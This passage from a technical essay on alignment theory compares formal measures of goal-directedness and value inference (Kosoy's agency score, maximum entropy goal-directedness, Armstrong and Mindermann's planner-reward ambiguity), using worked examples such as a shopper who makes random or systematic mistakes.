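The construction mixes two parts. The first is the ordinary simplicity-weighted mixture of worlds. The second behaves exactly like the first as long as the agent does nothing, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any other action. Suppose the first part has about 1 per cent of the weight and the second has 99. Acting yields a reward of at most 1 in the first part and nothing in the second, so its expected value is at most about 0.01. Doing nothing yields the same reward in both parts. If that reward is 0.02, the agent does nothing, even if acting would in fact yield fifty times as much.

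The agent can't learn from experience that it is mistaken, because both parts predict the same observations while it is idle, so their weights never change. It starts acting only if it comes to expect less than about 0.01 from staying idle, because it then has little to lose. Leike and Hutter note that the threat can't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward, because the threatened loss comes later. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to narrower classes of possible worlds by pairing each world with a copy that includes the threat, so the problem also arises for beliefs that don't cover everything computable.

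Legg and Hutter's older measure, proposed in 2007, defines a policy's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds given more weight. Leike and Hutter show that for some choices of the universal machine used to measure simplicity, a policy that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. For others, an AIXI built for a different machine scores close to zero. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

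Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", the belief counterpart of the watchman who doesn't care. It requires an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps, say 50. The prior is defined by a universal Turing machine that reads the first 50 bits of every program as a mask, which scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the world. All masks have the same weight, so the agent expects the same things to happen whatever it does, and every policy is optimal. An observer who ascribes this belief to an agent gets a g of 0 for every goal. Leike and Hutter regard the machine as unnatural because its shortest program has to be longer than the agent's lifetime.

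Kosoy's remedy is to subtract the description length of the beliefs as well as that of the goal. To describe the belief that anything other than inaction leads to disaster, we need 8 bits for inaction and, we assume, another 7 for the threat. This hardly helps under the even baseline, because the man in the field without mines still scores 166 − 15 − 15 = 136 after we subtract 15 bits each for the goal and the beliefs. Her 2023 formula, which starts from the length of the simplest policy that does as well, gives him at most 8 − 30 = −22. It also prevents more complicated policies from scoring well through beliefs tailored to them, because those beliefs have to contain the policy, as with the curtain.

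If we have read Kosoy's 2020 definition correctly, one can raise an agent's score by encoding its policy in its beliefs, provided the beliefs leave a little room for doubt. Kosoy wrote that one can't cheat in this way. The definition's penalty is prohibitive for beliefs that rule out worlds the standard prior allows, but the dogmatic agent still gives the ordinary worlds a weight of 1 per cent. By our calculation, the penalty is then at most log2 101, or 6.7 bits, whatever the policy. This makes no difference to an idle agent, whose 8-bit policy already limits its score. But suppose a machine works through a patternless list of 1,000 two-way choices, and we ascribe to it the goal of staying alive and the belief that departing from the list is almost certainly fatal. A policy that does as well has to contain nearly the whole list, so the machine's score could approach 1,000 − 15 − 7 = 978.

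Leike and Hutter's upper limits for translating between machines show a similar asymmetry. The limit on the extra bits an ordinary machine needs to run programs written for the dogmatic one includes the length of the policy. In the other direction, the limit is only about 7 bits when the ordinary part has 1 per cent of the weight. The 2020 charge resembles the direction with the small limit, and the 2023 formula resembles the one whose limit includes the policy's length.

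This also qualifies Kosoy's claim that her measure, unlike the older one, changes by no more than a constant from one machine to another. The claim is true for any two given machines, but the constant may be 1,000 bits or more for a machine built around a 1,000-bit policy, and can be much smaller for one built around doing nothing.

None of these formulas gives the man in the field a score above zero under the simplicity-weighted baseline if his policy is simply to stand still. But unlike the dogmatic agent, he would presumably reconsider if an engineer showed him a map of the minefield or a dog ran across it unharmed. Including those responses makes his policy longer and less like a reflex, so ordinary fear can leave room for agency in a way that dogma doesn't.

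### Sitting still and thinking

Someone who sits working out a proof also does nothing an onlooker can see. If we draw the boundary at her muscles, her policy for the evening is the same as the watchman's, and she scores about −2. But most people would say she is pursuing a goal with some effort.

Kosoy has considered whether agency and values depend only on a system's behaviour or also on how the system produces it. Her earlier measure, which takes a boundary as given, looks purely behavioural because it depends only on the policy. On closer examination, she concluded that the physicalist measure of 2021, which also depends on the agent's source code, is far from purely behavioural. She had thought this dependence might be a minor difference, since the code mainly serves to locate the agent in the universe.

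Her reason is that the theory counts running a program as an action. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* assumes that the agent has access to a computer, which Kosoy calls the "envelope". The agent can tell the computer to run a program, and its next observation may be the program's result. A policy therefore specifies which computations the agent runs and what it does with the results, as well as how it moves. Kosoy says that in a sense the policy reflects the agent's "conscious thoughts".

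Suppose the woman in the chair is trying to factor a 40-digit number that someone has handed her. At each of 50 steps, she does nothing outwardly and runs one short calculation in her head. We assume that her goal takes 40 bits to describe, that her way of choosing calculations takes 400 bits, and that no shorter program finds the factors within 50 steps. Her score can then be as high as 360, even though she hasn't moved.

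Her skill counts because of the limit of 50 short calculations. A program that tries every possible divisor is very short, but it could take up to about 10^20 divisions. If her envelope could do all of them in one step, "run the search" would be a sufficient policy and her score would drop to nearly nothing. Kosoy therefore treats the envelope's computing power as another characteristic of an agent's intelligence, alongside g.

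Thinking can even count as something that happens to the agent. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* points out that an agent that runs simulations of itself should expect to experience them. This is not so when one draws an ordinary boundary between agent and world. For the two kinds of evaluation to agree, the article has to assume that the computer's other programs are not entangled with the agent's choices. A person who imagines how she would act in a burning house runs at most a very crude simulation of herself, so it isn't clear how far the point about simulations applies to her.

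Once thoughts count as actions, an observer could also credit the motionless watchman, or the rock, with complex thoughts. Kosoy therefore requires that any computation the agent is said to run be physically manifest. Something in the woman's brain would have been different if a division had come out differently, but nothing in the rock would have been. Kosoy adds that this condition is necessary but may be too weak, since it doesn't seem to causally link the computation to what the agent observes. If a laptop in the next room happened to be factoring the same number, the computation would be manifest in the world even if the woman in the chair were asleep.

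The observer also has to specify which of the agent's actions run which programs. Kosoy suggests that the definition of g may need to penalize the complexity of that specification. Without such a penalty, an observer could write a specification in which the watchman's 50 idle steps count as commands for the laptop's 50 divisions.

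## A person who makes random mistakes

The rock, the thermostat, the blue-firing robot and the watchman all follow their rules without error, but people misread labels and press the wrong buttons. In the simplest case, these mistakes follow no pattern, so an observer can't use one to predict the next.

Suppose a shopper buys 100 things. Two sellers offer identical versions of each, at prices that always differ by £1. She wants to spend as little as possible, and we assume this goal takes 15 bits to describe. Now and then she misreads a price and buys from the more expensive seller.

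### Scores by number of mistakes

Under the even baseline, all 2^100 sequences of purchases are equally likely. About 2^44.1 of them contain ten mistakes or fewer, so if she gets 90 purchases right, g is 100 − 44.1 = 55.9. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Purchases right | Chance that a random policy does as well | g | A for "spend as little as possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10^30 | 100 | 85 |
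| 90 | 1 in 65 million billion | 55.9 | 40.9 |
| 75 | 1 in 3.5 million | 21.8 | 6.8 |
| 60 | 1 in 35 | 5.1 | −9.9 |
| 50 | more than half | 0.9 | −14.1 |

Ten mistakes in a hundred purchases reduce her score by more than half, although nobody watching her would doubt her goal. The earliest mistakes lower g the most. The first lowers it by 6.7 bits, the first ten by an average of 4.4 bits each, and the next fifteen by an average of 2.3 bits each. The score crosses zero at 71 correct purchases. When she gets fewer than 68 right, indifference, which takes 3 bits to describe, explains her purchases better than thrift does.

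A shopper who errs one time in ten averages ten mistakes per outing, but the number varies. In about three outings out of four she will make between 7 and 13 mistakes, and g will lie between 66.0 (for 7 mistakes) and 47.1 (for 13).

Observing more purchases helps if her record is better than chance. In the long run each purchase adds about 0.53 bits to g at an error rate of 10 per cent, 0.19 bits at 25 per cent and 0.03 bits at 40 per cent. Someone who gets 600 purchases right out of 1,000 has a g of 32.8 and a score of 17.8, so even a very careless saver eventually meets the criterion. She doesn't meet it after only 100 purchases, but an ordinary onlooker would be unsure then too, since one random buyer in 35 does at least as well.

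### The coin-flipper

The last row describes someone who tosses a coin for each purchase. The goal of saving money scores −14.1. The goal of making exactly these 100 purchases has a g of 100, but listing them takes 100 bits and the instruction takes a few more, say 105 in total, so it scores −5. Indifference scores highest, at −3, which is the right answer.

About one coin-flipper in 62,000 gets 71 or more purchases right by luck and so scores above zero for thrift. Others will happen to favour the seller on the left, but by the bound on false positives, fewer than one in a thousand coin-flippers will reach a score of 10 for any goal at all.

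This verdict depends on scoring the purchases that the coin produced. Suppose we instead score the policy "toss a coin each time" against a baseline of deterministic policies, and the goal is to get all 100 purchases right, with no credit for getting only some right. The coin-flipper succeeds with probability 2^(−100), so her policy has a positive expected value. Every deterministic policy has an expected value of zero, except the one that gets every purchase right. Only one policy in 2^100 then does at least as well as hers, so g is 100 and she counts as a very capable saver. To avoid this, we have to treat the tosses as settled before calculating g, as we do here.

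At the start of a project on goal-directedness, Morgan Rogers expected purely random behaviour to lie at one extreme of the spectrum, but added in *Goal-directedness* (2022) that this depends on what "purely random" means. The coin-flipper, for example, belongs at the bottom of the scale, but with the all-or-nothing goal, a small change in how we represent her randomness moves her nearly to the top.

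### Writing the mistakes into the goal

An observer could say that the shopper who gets 90 purchases right wants to spend as little as possible except on ten particular purchases, where she prefers to pay more. She satisfies that goal perfectly, so its g is 100. Does the criterion rank this goal above plain thrift?

The answer depends on how many bits it takes to list the exceptions. There are C(100,10), or about 17 trillion, ways to choose ten purchases out of a hundred, so specifying which ten takes log2 C(100,10) = 44.0 bits. Stating that there are ten takes another log2 101 = 6.7 bits if every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The list raises g by 44.1 bits but lengthens the goal by 50.6, so the elaborate goal scores 34.4 and thrift scores 40.9. Thrift is ahead by 6.5 bits, or about 90 to 1.

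The margin is narrower than it sounds, because all of it comes from having to state the number of exceptions. In a language that expressed "ten" in a bit or two, it would almost disappear. It doesn't vary much with how careless she is, going from 6.1 bits at 25 mistakes to 5.3 at 40.

The observer could also excuse only some of the mistakes. Naming one of them takes 6.6 bits, plus the bits for the number excused, and raises g by only 3.2. Each such goal has little weight by itself, but there are 1,023 ways to excuse one or more of ten mistakes. By our calculation, these goals together have about 9 per cent of the weight of plain thrift, so the criterion still favours plain thrift fairly strongly.

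It gives this answer because the shopper fits the assumption behind the weights, which is that a system meets some standard of competence and otherwise behaves randomly. Mistakes that follow a rule would take far fewer bits to describe.

The simplicity-weighted baseline removes the margin between the two goals, which now tie, up to a constant that depends on the programming language. We assume that the policy "buy from the cheaper seller" takes 17 bits. This policy serves thrift at least as well as she does, so for thrift g is at most about 17 and A is at most about 17 − 15 = 2. Only her own purchases serve the elaborate goal perfectly, and the shortest program for them is the same rule with the list of exceptions, at 17 + 50.6 = 67.6 bits. The elaborate goal takes 15 + 50.6 = 65.6 bits, so its score is also at most about 2, because the list adds the same 50.6 bits to g and to K(U).

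Goals that excuse only some of her mistakes are ruled out. If a goal excuses one mistake, she makes nine mistakes by that goal's standard and the plain 17-bit rule makes only one, so g stays at 17 or less, while excusing the mistake adds 13 bits to the goal. The tie is between the goal that excuses none of her mistakes and the goal that excuses all of them.

Kosoy noted that an AI could infer people's values this way even if they aren't perfect agents, because g can be less than infinite. She suspected that the utility function then becomes "somewhat ambiguous", and thought that one could probably resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily, or perhaps by a risk-averse method. An arbitrary choice between the shopper's two possible goals matters only where they differ. But a policy covers purchases the shopper hasn't made yet, so some of the ten exceptions may lie in the future. An AI that settled on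 the elaborate goal would buy from the more expensive seller whenever she would have done so by mistake.

The result can be worse than a tie if the perfect policy isn't short. Suppose that delivery charges and discounts complicate the prices, so that the rule for finding the cheaper offer takes 60 bits. A crude 20-bit rule that ignores the small print is right 95 times out of 100. The shopper reads all the small print correctly but makes ten random mistakes, none of them on the five purchases the crude rule gets wrong. The crude rule saves more money than she does, so her score for thrift is at most 20 − 15 = 5. To reproduce her purchases exactly, a program can use the crude rule and list the 15 places where she departs from it, which takes about 84.5 bits. If no shorter program does so, the elaborate goal can score up to 84.5 − 65.6 = 18.9. Her mistakes then count as intentional under the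 criterion, because only a goal that counts them as correct gives her any credit for reading the small print.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Another measure builds imperfection in from the start. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and his co-authors ask how well the hypothesis that a system pursues U predicts what it does, compared with a guess that treats all its options as equally likely. A goal alone doesn't predict how often its owner will slip, so they construct a model for every level of competence. For each expected utility that some policy could attain, the model is the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, takes the model m that predicts best:

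MEG(U) = max over m of the expected sum, over all choices, of [log m(choice made) − log(1/number of options)].

Here m(choice made) is the probability the model gives to the system's choice, given what the system observed. For a single choice, the model gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × value). β measures rationality, with β = 0 for an agent that chooses uniformly at random and infinite β for one that never errs.

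Their first example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best model has β = log 2, which gives the mouse an 80 per cent chance of moving towards the cheese. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50 under this model and −0.69 under a model that gives left and right equal probability, so MEG is 0.19. MEG is 0.69 for a mouse that always finds the cheese.

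Uniformly random behaviour has a MEG of 0 for every goal, so a coin-flipper doesn't count as goal-directed, even without a penalty for description length. MEG is also 0 for any goal that the system can't affect. If only one policy is best for U, that policy has the maximum MEG, and so does the worst policy if there is only one. A shopper who always paid the higher price would have as high a MEG for thrift as one who never did. A footnote in the paper suggests multiplying by −1 when a policy does worse than chance. Kosoy's g doesn't need this correction, because every policy does at least as well as the worst one.

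With logarithms to base 2, MEG for our shopper's thrift is 53.1 bits at 90 purchases right, 18.9 at 75, 2.9 at 60 and 0 at 50. Each value is at most three bits below g. By a standard inequality for coin tosses, g can't be smaller than MEG for anyone who does better than chance.

However, the measure has no term for the complexity of the goal, so an observer can write the mistakes into the goal. The goal with ten exceptions gets the full 100 bits. The paper deals with this by measuring goal-directedness only towards chosen variables, such as the state of the world, and leaving out the system's own actions. If the shopper's goal may depend only on her total bill, it can't single out ten purchases. The goal could still be a bill that corresponds to exactly ten mistakes, and by our calculation that goal gets 56.0 bits, slightly more than thrift. A penalty of a few bits for stating the number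 ten would put thrift ahead.

The experiments in the paper use a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. The goal square is worth 10, the cliff squares −10, and every other square −1. In the first experiment, the agent acted at random a fraction ε of the time. With ε at 0.1, MEG for the grid's own reward was 2.4 (in natural logarithms). It fell to 0.20 at 0.5 and to less than 0.01 from 0.7 upwards. When a neural network was used to find the best-fitting utility function, the values were higher but fell in the same way, from 26.1 to about 0.1.

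The second experiment kept the agent optimal and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8 at three squares, then rose slightly to 18.9 at four. The network's figure stayed between 32 and 35. According to the paper, the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares fits it better. With one goal square, the network's figure of 34.3 was below the 37.8 for the true reward, which shows that the search can miss the best goal.

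A comparison of the two experiments suggests that acting at random 10 per cent of the time cut MEG for the true reward from 37.8 to 2.4, a far steeper drop than our shopper's. This is probably because of the cliff. MEG's models of imperfect agents make most of their mistakes where mistakes lose little reward, but a random action is as likely to take the agent towards the cliff as to waste a move.

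We can check this by changing the shopper's stakes. Suppose the prices differ by £10 for half of her purchases and by a penny for the other half. She still makes ten mistakes.

| Ten mistakes in 100 purchases | g for thrift | MEG for thrift, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All differences £1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| Five at £10, five at a penny | 32.1 | 26.6 |
| All ten at a penny | 66.4 | 63.9 |

A person scores as more purposeful on both measures if she is careless only when little depends on it, which agrees with ordinary judgement. But someone whose mistakes are random, like the shopper in the middle row, loses almost half her score on both measures because she makes mistakes on expensive and cheap items alike.

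*Measuring Goal-Directedness* presents these experiments as preliminary. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the system's environment, which is hard to do for a person. Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) tried a related idea in richer settings, including simple games and a fine-tuned language model. They trained classifiers to recognise policies that are near-optimal for some reward function.

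### Trying and succeeding

All of these scores rise with success, but one can try without succeeding. adamShimi (2020), in *Focus*, gives the example of AlphaGo, which would consistently lose to the stronger program AlphaZero. AlphaGo still seems just as directed at winning, and so does a bad Go player. He allows that some minimum competence may be necessary, because if you play badly enough, it becomes debatable whether you are trying at all.

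Rogers makes the same objection with animals. If a zebra swims across a river as fast as it can, its behaviour should count as equally goal-directed whether or not a crocodile catches it. A later post in the same series, *Goal-directedness*, adds a chess player who loses more often than she wins, so "she is trying to lose" might explain her games better than "she is trying to win". It also describes a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. We have good reason to think wasps don't want to be in traps, yet the goal of being in the trap fits the wasp's behaviour better than the goal of collecting sugar.

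Kosoy's criterion already deals with some of this. It uses the expected value of a policy, so the zebra that escapes and the zebra that doesn't get the same score if they would have swum in the same way. Also, g depends on rank, so a chess player who wins one game in fifty against a grandmaster has a high g for winning, because she does better than nearly all random players. Her g for losing is close to 0, because nearly all of them lose at least as often.

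The wasp is harder to explain, because it doesn't get sugar home. Rogers's remedy is to describe both the agent's goal and its limits: how far it can search ahead, what it can observe, and where its beliefs about the world are wrong. Each departure from a perfectly informed and rational agent makes the explanation more complex. The wasp's main departure is that it overestimates its chance of getting out again.

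To test the remedy, we assume that a wasp may face any of 60 situations, and that in each it can fly in one of two directions. The sweeter smell comes from a trap in 20 of the situations and from a flower or fallen fruit in the other 40. The wasp always follows the sweeter smell. Each goal takes 12 bits to describe, and the false belief about traps takes 10.

| Explanation | A, trap situations only | A, all 60 situations |
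|---|---|---|
| It wants to be in the trap | 8 | 8 |
| It wants to bring sugar home, true beliefs | −12 | −4.8 |
| It wants to bring sugar home and thinks it can leave the trap | −2 | 38 |

An observer who considers only the traps still concludes, by a margin of 10 bits, that the wasp wants to be in one, because that explanation needs no false belief. The remedy works once the observer also considers the flowers, because the false belief has to be stated only once and the goal of bringing sugar home then explains 60 choices, while the goal of being in a trap explains 20.

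Modelling limited knowledge helps less with random mistakes. Suppose the shopper who got 60 purchases right has very poor eyesight. She catches a blurred glimpse of the two prices, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and always buys whatever looks cheaper. If a camera had recorded what she saw, we could treat the glimpses as her inputs. No other policy does as well in expectation as following them, so g would be 100. Her score would rise from −9.9 to 85, less a few bits for the belief that the glimpses are informative.

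Without the recording, an observer has to guess which 40 glimpses misled her. Specifying the 40 that match her mistakes takes 93.5 bits, plus 6.7 to state how many there are. This raises g by only 94.9, so her score is −15.1, lower than if the observer had not mentioned her eyesight. Saying that her glimpses are right 60 per cent of the time takes few bits, but it predicts only that she will be right 60 per cent of the time, and MEG already counts this as 2.9 bits.

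Listing misleading glimpses takes as many bits as listing exceptions to the goal. Contrived goals and contrived beliefs can each fit any behaviour, as the curtain example showed, and Rogers conjectures that contrived limits on an agent's knowledge or reasoning can too, with about the same number of bits. A description of the agent's reasoning could even replace the goal, since a planner that always picks the worst action for the opposite goal behaves just like one that always picks the best action for the original goal.

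We can therefore tell the earnest but incompetent shopper from an indifferent one only with evidence from outside the 100 purchases, such as an eye test. If she can identify the lower price only 60 per cent of the time when a prize depends on it, then 60 correct purchases is the best she could do by trying. If she can do it every time, she wasn't trying very hard. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Everitt and colleagues took this approach in 2025, using a measure that accounts for an agent's capabilities, and found that goal-directedness in language models is measurably distinct from performance. The 2026 paper examines the model's internals to judge the agent's behaviour against its beliefs as well as the facts.

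Both methods rely on further assumptions about what counts as a capability or a belief. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues for this reason that no such measure is objective, and that each indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. The shopper's score partly supports this, since it changed by 95 bits when we drew the boundary at her eyes instead of at the price tags. But an optician can check whether her eyesight is poor.

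The objection remains stronger under the simplicity-weighted baseline. Suppose a novice thinks for ten minutes about every chess move but wins only as many games as the program "take the most valuable piece you can" would. However hard she thinks, her score for winning can't exceed the few bits by which that program is longer than the goal. Penalizing computation doesn't help her, because the program is also fast. Kosoy called her 2020 definition a measure of goal-directed intelligence, and a low score is a fair measure of the novice's intelligence at chess, though a poor one of how much she wants to win.

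## A person with systematic biases

A goal that counts random mistakes as correct has to list each one, but a single rule can cover mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose the shopper again makes ten mistakes in 100 purchases, but now she buys from the more expensive seller exactly when she is tired, and an onlooker can tell when she is tired. We assume that "the other way round when tired" adds 12 bits to any goal or policy.

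### A bias that passes for a preference

| Goal | K(U) | A, even baseline | Highest possible A, simplicity-weighted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend as little as possible | 15 | 40.9 | about 2 |
| Spend as little as possible, but pay more when tired | 27 | 73 | about 2 |
| Spend as little as possible, but anything will do when tired | 25 | 65 | about −8 |

Plain thrift scores the same as it did with random mistakes, since g depends on the number of mistakes, not their timing. The second goal fits all 100 purchases. It raises g by the same 44 bits as the list of ten exceptions did, but adds 12 bits to the goal instead of 50.6. Under the even baseline it is nearly 5 billion times as probable as plain thrift, so by this criterion the shopper likes to pay more when she is tired.

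The rule makes up for its 12 bits even if it accounts for only four of the ten mistakes. Watching her for longer makes the problem worse. After 1,000 purchases at the same rate, the exception raises g by about 465 bits, so even a very intricate bias would count as a preference.

Tired people are more often careless than consistently wrong, so suppose she gets only five of the ten tired purchases wrong. Thrift then scores 58.8 and the goal of not caring when tired scores 65, ahead by about 75 to 1. That result isn't absurd for a shopper, who may well care less about a pound at the end of the day. But by the same calculation, we would conclude that a surgeon whose hand shakes after a long shift no longer cares where she cuts, which is absurd.

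Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, worries that human biases may be too many and too systematic for even a very capable method to separate from what people value. A day earlier, in an overview of the protocol, he had suggested more hopefully that a preference for simple utility functions would tend to pick out the user's real values, because a function that included the user's shortcomings would be more complex. That function is more complex here, at 27 bits against 15, but the exception also adds 44 bits to g, which outweighs the 12 extra bits of complexity. The suggestion works only for biases whose rules are nearly as long as a list of the mistakes they explain, and such mistakes are close to random.

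### When the tie breaks

The two goals tie under the simplicity-weighted baseline, as they did for random mistakes, if no program shorter than the flawless rule saves as much money as she does.

The tie breaks in favour of the bias if a crude program can save as much as she does. In the earlier case, finding the cheaper offer requires a 60-bit rule that reads the small print, but a crude 20-bit rule that ignores it is right 95 times out of 100. Suppose the shopper reads the small print perfectly except when tired. The crude rule still saves more than she does, so her score for thrift is at most 5. A program of about 64.8 bits can match her purchases exactly by combining the crude rule with the rule about tiredness and a list of the five purchases that the crude rule gets wrong. If no shorter program can match them, the goal with the exception for tiredness can score up to 37.8.

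The opposite happens if the bias is a shortcut. Suppose a second shopper simply follows the 20-bit rule because she never looks at delivery charges. Her five mistakes are as systematic as the tired shopper's ten. We could ascribe to her the goal of spending as little as possible with delivery charges left out of account, at 27 bits. But the same 20-bit program serves this goal and plain thrift as well as she does, so the limits are −7 and 5. Thrift is ahead by 12 bits because ignoring the charges makes her policy shorter, while writing that into the goal makes the goal longer. (If "lowest listed price" is as short as "lowest total cost", the lead disappears.)

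So we can use this baseline to identify a bias that saves the person some thinking, but if a bias complicates an otherwise good policy, explaining the behaviour as a bias will at best score the same as explaining it as a preference.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann put the problem in more general terms. They describe a person by a reward, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. A planner and reward are compatible with a person if the planner, given that reward, returns her policy. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help the observer choose between compatible pairs.

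Even then, every reward is compatible with every policy, because we can pair any reward with a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward it receives. To say how probable someone's behaviour is given her reward, we need to know how probable each planner is, and we can't learn that from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

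An assistant that can't rule out any reward may do badly. Applied here, an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward will be at least half the worst possible. For example, if the shopper might want to spend as little or as much as possible, an assistant that buys half of the items from each seller has half the worst possible shortfall in both cases, and any other split does worse in one of them.

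One would normally deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. The main result of the paper is that this doesn't work here. Applying a planner to a reward takes only a short program, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy it produces. Three pairs come close to that minimum because one can build them from the policy itself:

- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward is 1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else.
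- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward is the negative of the greedy planner's.
- An indifferent planner returns the policy regardless of the reward, and its reward is zero everywhere.

We can also reverse both the planner and the reward of any pair without changing the policy, and this adds only a few bits to the description. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward from its opposite. These results hold only in programming languages in which such operations are short.

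We can list the pairs for the tired shopper, whose policy takes 17 + 12 = 29 bits. We assume that "take the best option" takes 2 bits, reversing a planner or a reward takes 1, turning a policy into a planner or a reward takes 2, and the zero reward takes 1.

| Planner | Reward | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option, but the worst when tired | Spend as little as possible | 29 |
| Takes the best option | Spend as little as possible, but pay more when tired | 29 |
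| Takes the worst option, but the best when tired | Spend as much as possible | 31 |
| Indifferent | Zero everywhere | 32 |
| Greedy | Do what she does | 33 |
| Anti-greedy | Don't do what she does | 35 |

If each pair has a prior probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length, the first two have about 41 per cent each, the third has 10 per cent, and the three degenerate pairs share the remaining 8. In this small example, simplicity counts only slightly against the degenerate pairs and does not distinguish between the first two.

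### Is the true explanation one of the simplest?

In the shopper's case, the intended pair is as short as any other. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that for a real person it would be longer than the degenerate pairs, so simplicity would count against it. They give three informal arguments for this.

One argument is that a reasonable pair has to contain many precise facts about biases. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. The pair must imply that this bias exists, how strong it is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A second argument is that judgements of rationality vary with whoever makes them. Americans and Indians, for example, have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so a pair that seems reasonable to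 us carries information about us as well as about the person. The last argument is that people have looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

A critic of the paper replied that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, might be sufficient. He accepted that the degenerate pairs are simple, but pointed out that the intended pair may be the shortest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to contain the policy. The three arguments don't rule this out. A pair can be enormously complex without being more complex than the policy, because human behaviour is enormously complex too.

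He also thought the argument would prove too much, since the same argument could be made about physics. The intended description of the universe consists of laws and initial conditions. A degenerate one has an empty initial state and a law that lists everything that ever happens. Another puts the whole history into the initial state and has laws that do nothing. Physicists haven't finished their search either, but few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. The critic suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient for inferring preferences, but claimed only that the paper hadn't shown it.

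Armstrong's answer relied on the bias function, which measures how far a person's behaviour falls short of the best for her reward in each situation. This function is zero everywhere for the greedy and indifferent pairs, and −1 at every step for the anti-greedy pair. For the true pair, it has a non-trivial value in almost every situation, so that pair must contain enough information to produce both the policy and the bias function. He compared the true pair to a compressed file that unpacks into two intricate pictures, which must be larger than a file containing only the first picture unless the second follows easily from the first.

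The critic objected that this assumes its conclusion, because if the intended pair is the shortest way to specify the policy, then also specifying the bias function adds almost no length. Armstrong agreed that there might be a simple way to derive the bias function from the policy. But nobody has found one, and he took that as evidence that none exists.

The tired shopper has a very simple bias function, which is £1 when she is tired and zero otherwise. We can derive it from the policy once we know which of the six pairs is right, and specifying that takes log2 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of biases. If a person has 20 independent biases and each could equally belong to the planner or the reward, there are 2^20, or about a million, pairs of roughly the same length. The critic may be right that the true pair need not be longer than the others, but a simplicity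 prior then gives it a probability of at most about one in a million. The paper's main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the conjecture.

People do sometimes choose an explanation of someone's behavior because it is simpler. The critic's example is a man who says he wants to help the poor but gives little, makes a show of what he gives, and chooses ineffective charities. We could say that he really cares and has a separate bias for each of these failings, or that he wants other people to think he cares. Someone who prefers the second explanation because it is much shorter is using something like Occam's razor. This reasoning works here because one motive replaces several biases, whereas the tired shopper has only one bias to explain.

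Armstrong and Mindermann ask how people can judge each other's preferences and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about likely rewards and about what counts as roughly rational behaviour that no one could learn from observation alone. Researchers can also supply such assumptions by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Evans and colleagues, who infer preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. In our example, this is like giving the observer a 5-bit term for tiredness that works in planners but not in goals. The intended pair then takes 22 bits and leads by 128 to 1.

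### Kosoy's answer

Kosoy thinks that behaviour can reveal a person's goals, and in *The learning-theoretic agenda* she says she argues the opposite of Armstrong and Mindermann. She rejects the greedy pair for the same reason as any other degenerate goal. Its reward is about as complex as the policy, so it gives the person an agency score close to zero.

Her criterion removes most of the shopper's pairs. Under the simplicity-weighted baseline, the greedy pair's reward scores at most 29 − 31 = −2. With the zero reward, g is 0. The reversed pairs fail because the criterion measures only how well a policy serves a goal. If the shopper's goal were to spend as much as possible, she would do worse than almost any random buyer, so g for that goal is close to 0.

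But this means the criterion fixes part of the planner in advance by assuming that people serve their goals unusually well. The assumption is sensible, but it is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so her criterion doesn't contradict their theorem. The criterion also doesn't rule out the first two pairs in the table, which still tie.

Kosoy hopes that the ambiguity shrinks as agents become more intelligent. In 2020 she conjectured, roughly, that if a policy is intelligent enough with respect to two different combinations of goal and beliefs, then the best policy for one is nearly the best for the other. An AI could then infer the wrong combination without doing much harm. She later wrote that she thought the formal statement was false, though another version might hold.

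The 2023 version holds the beliefs fixed and concerns the ideal agent AIXI. The claim is that if AIXI has the same policy for two goals, the goals are "locally equivalent", meaning that among courses of events sufficiently similar to any given one, the second goal is the first multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. According to a note added to the article, this is also false as stated. If any goal is changed to zero for everything that follows some action the best policy never takes, the policy is still optimal, but the new goal is not equivalent to the original. One possible repair is to compare the goals only over events that the policy can lead to. Kosoy warned that this might not be enough for an AI that is supposed to pursue the person's goal better than the person does.

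None of this covers someone who is right nine times out of ten. Kosoy writes that one can presumably infer a goal more or less perfectly only as g goes to infinity, but in that limit the agent is already optimal, so the AI can't improve on it. For any finite g, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully. She therefore wants to give the AI some advantage over the person, such as more actions or faster computation. But if the AI inferred the wrong one of the shopper's two goals, that advantage would only make it better at overpaying.

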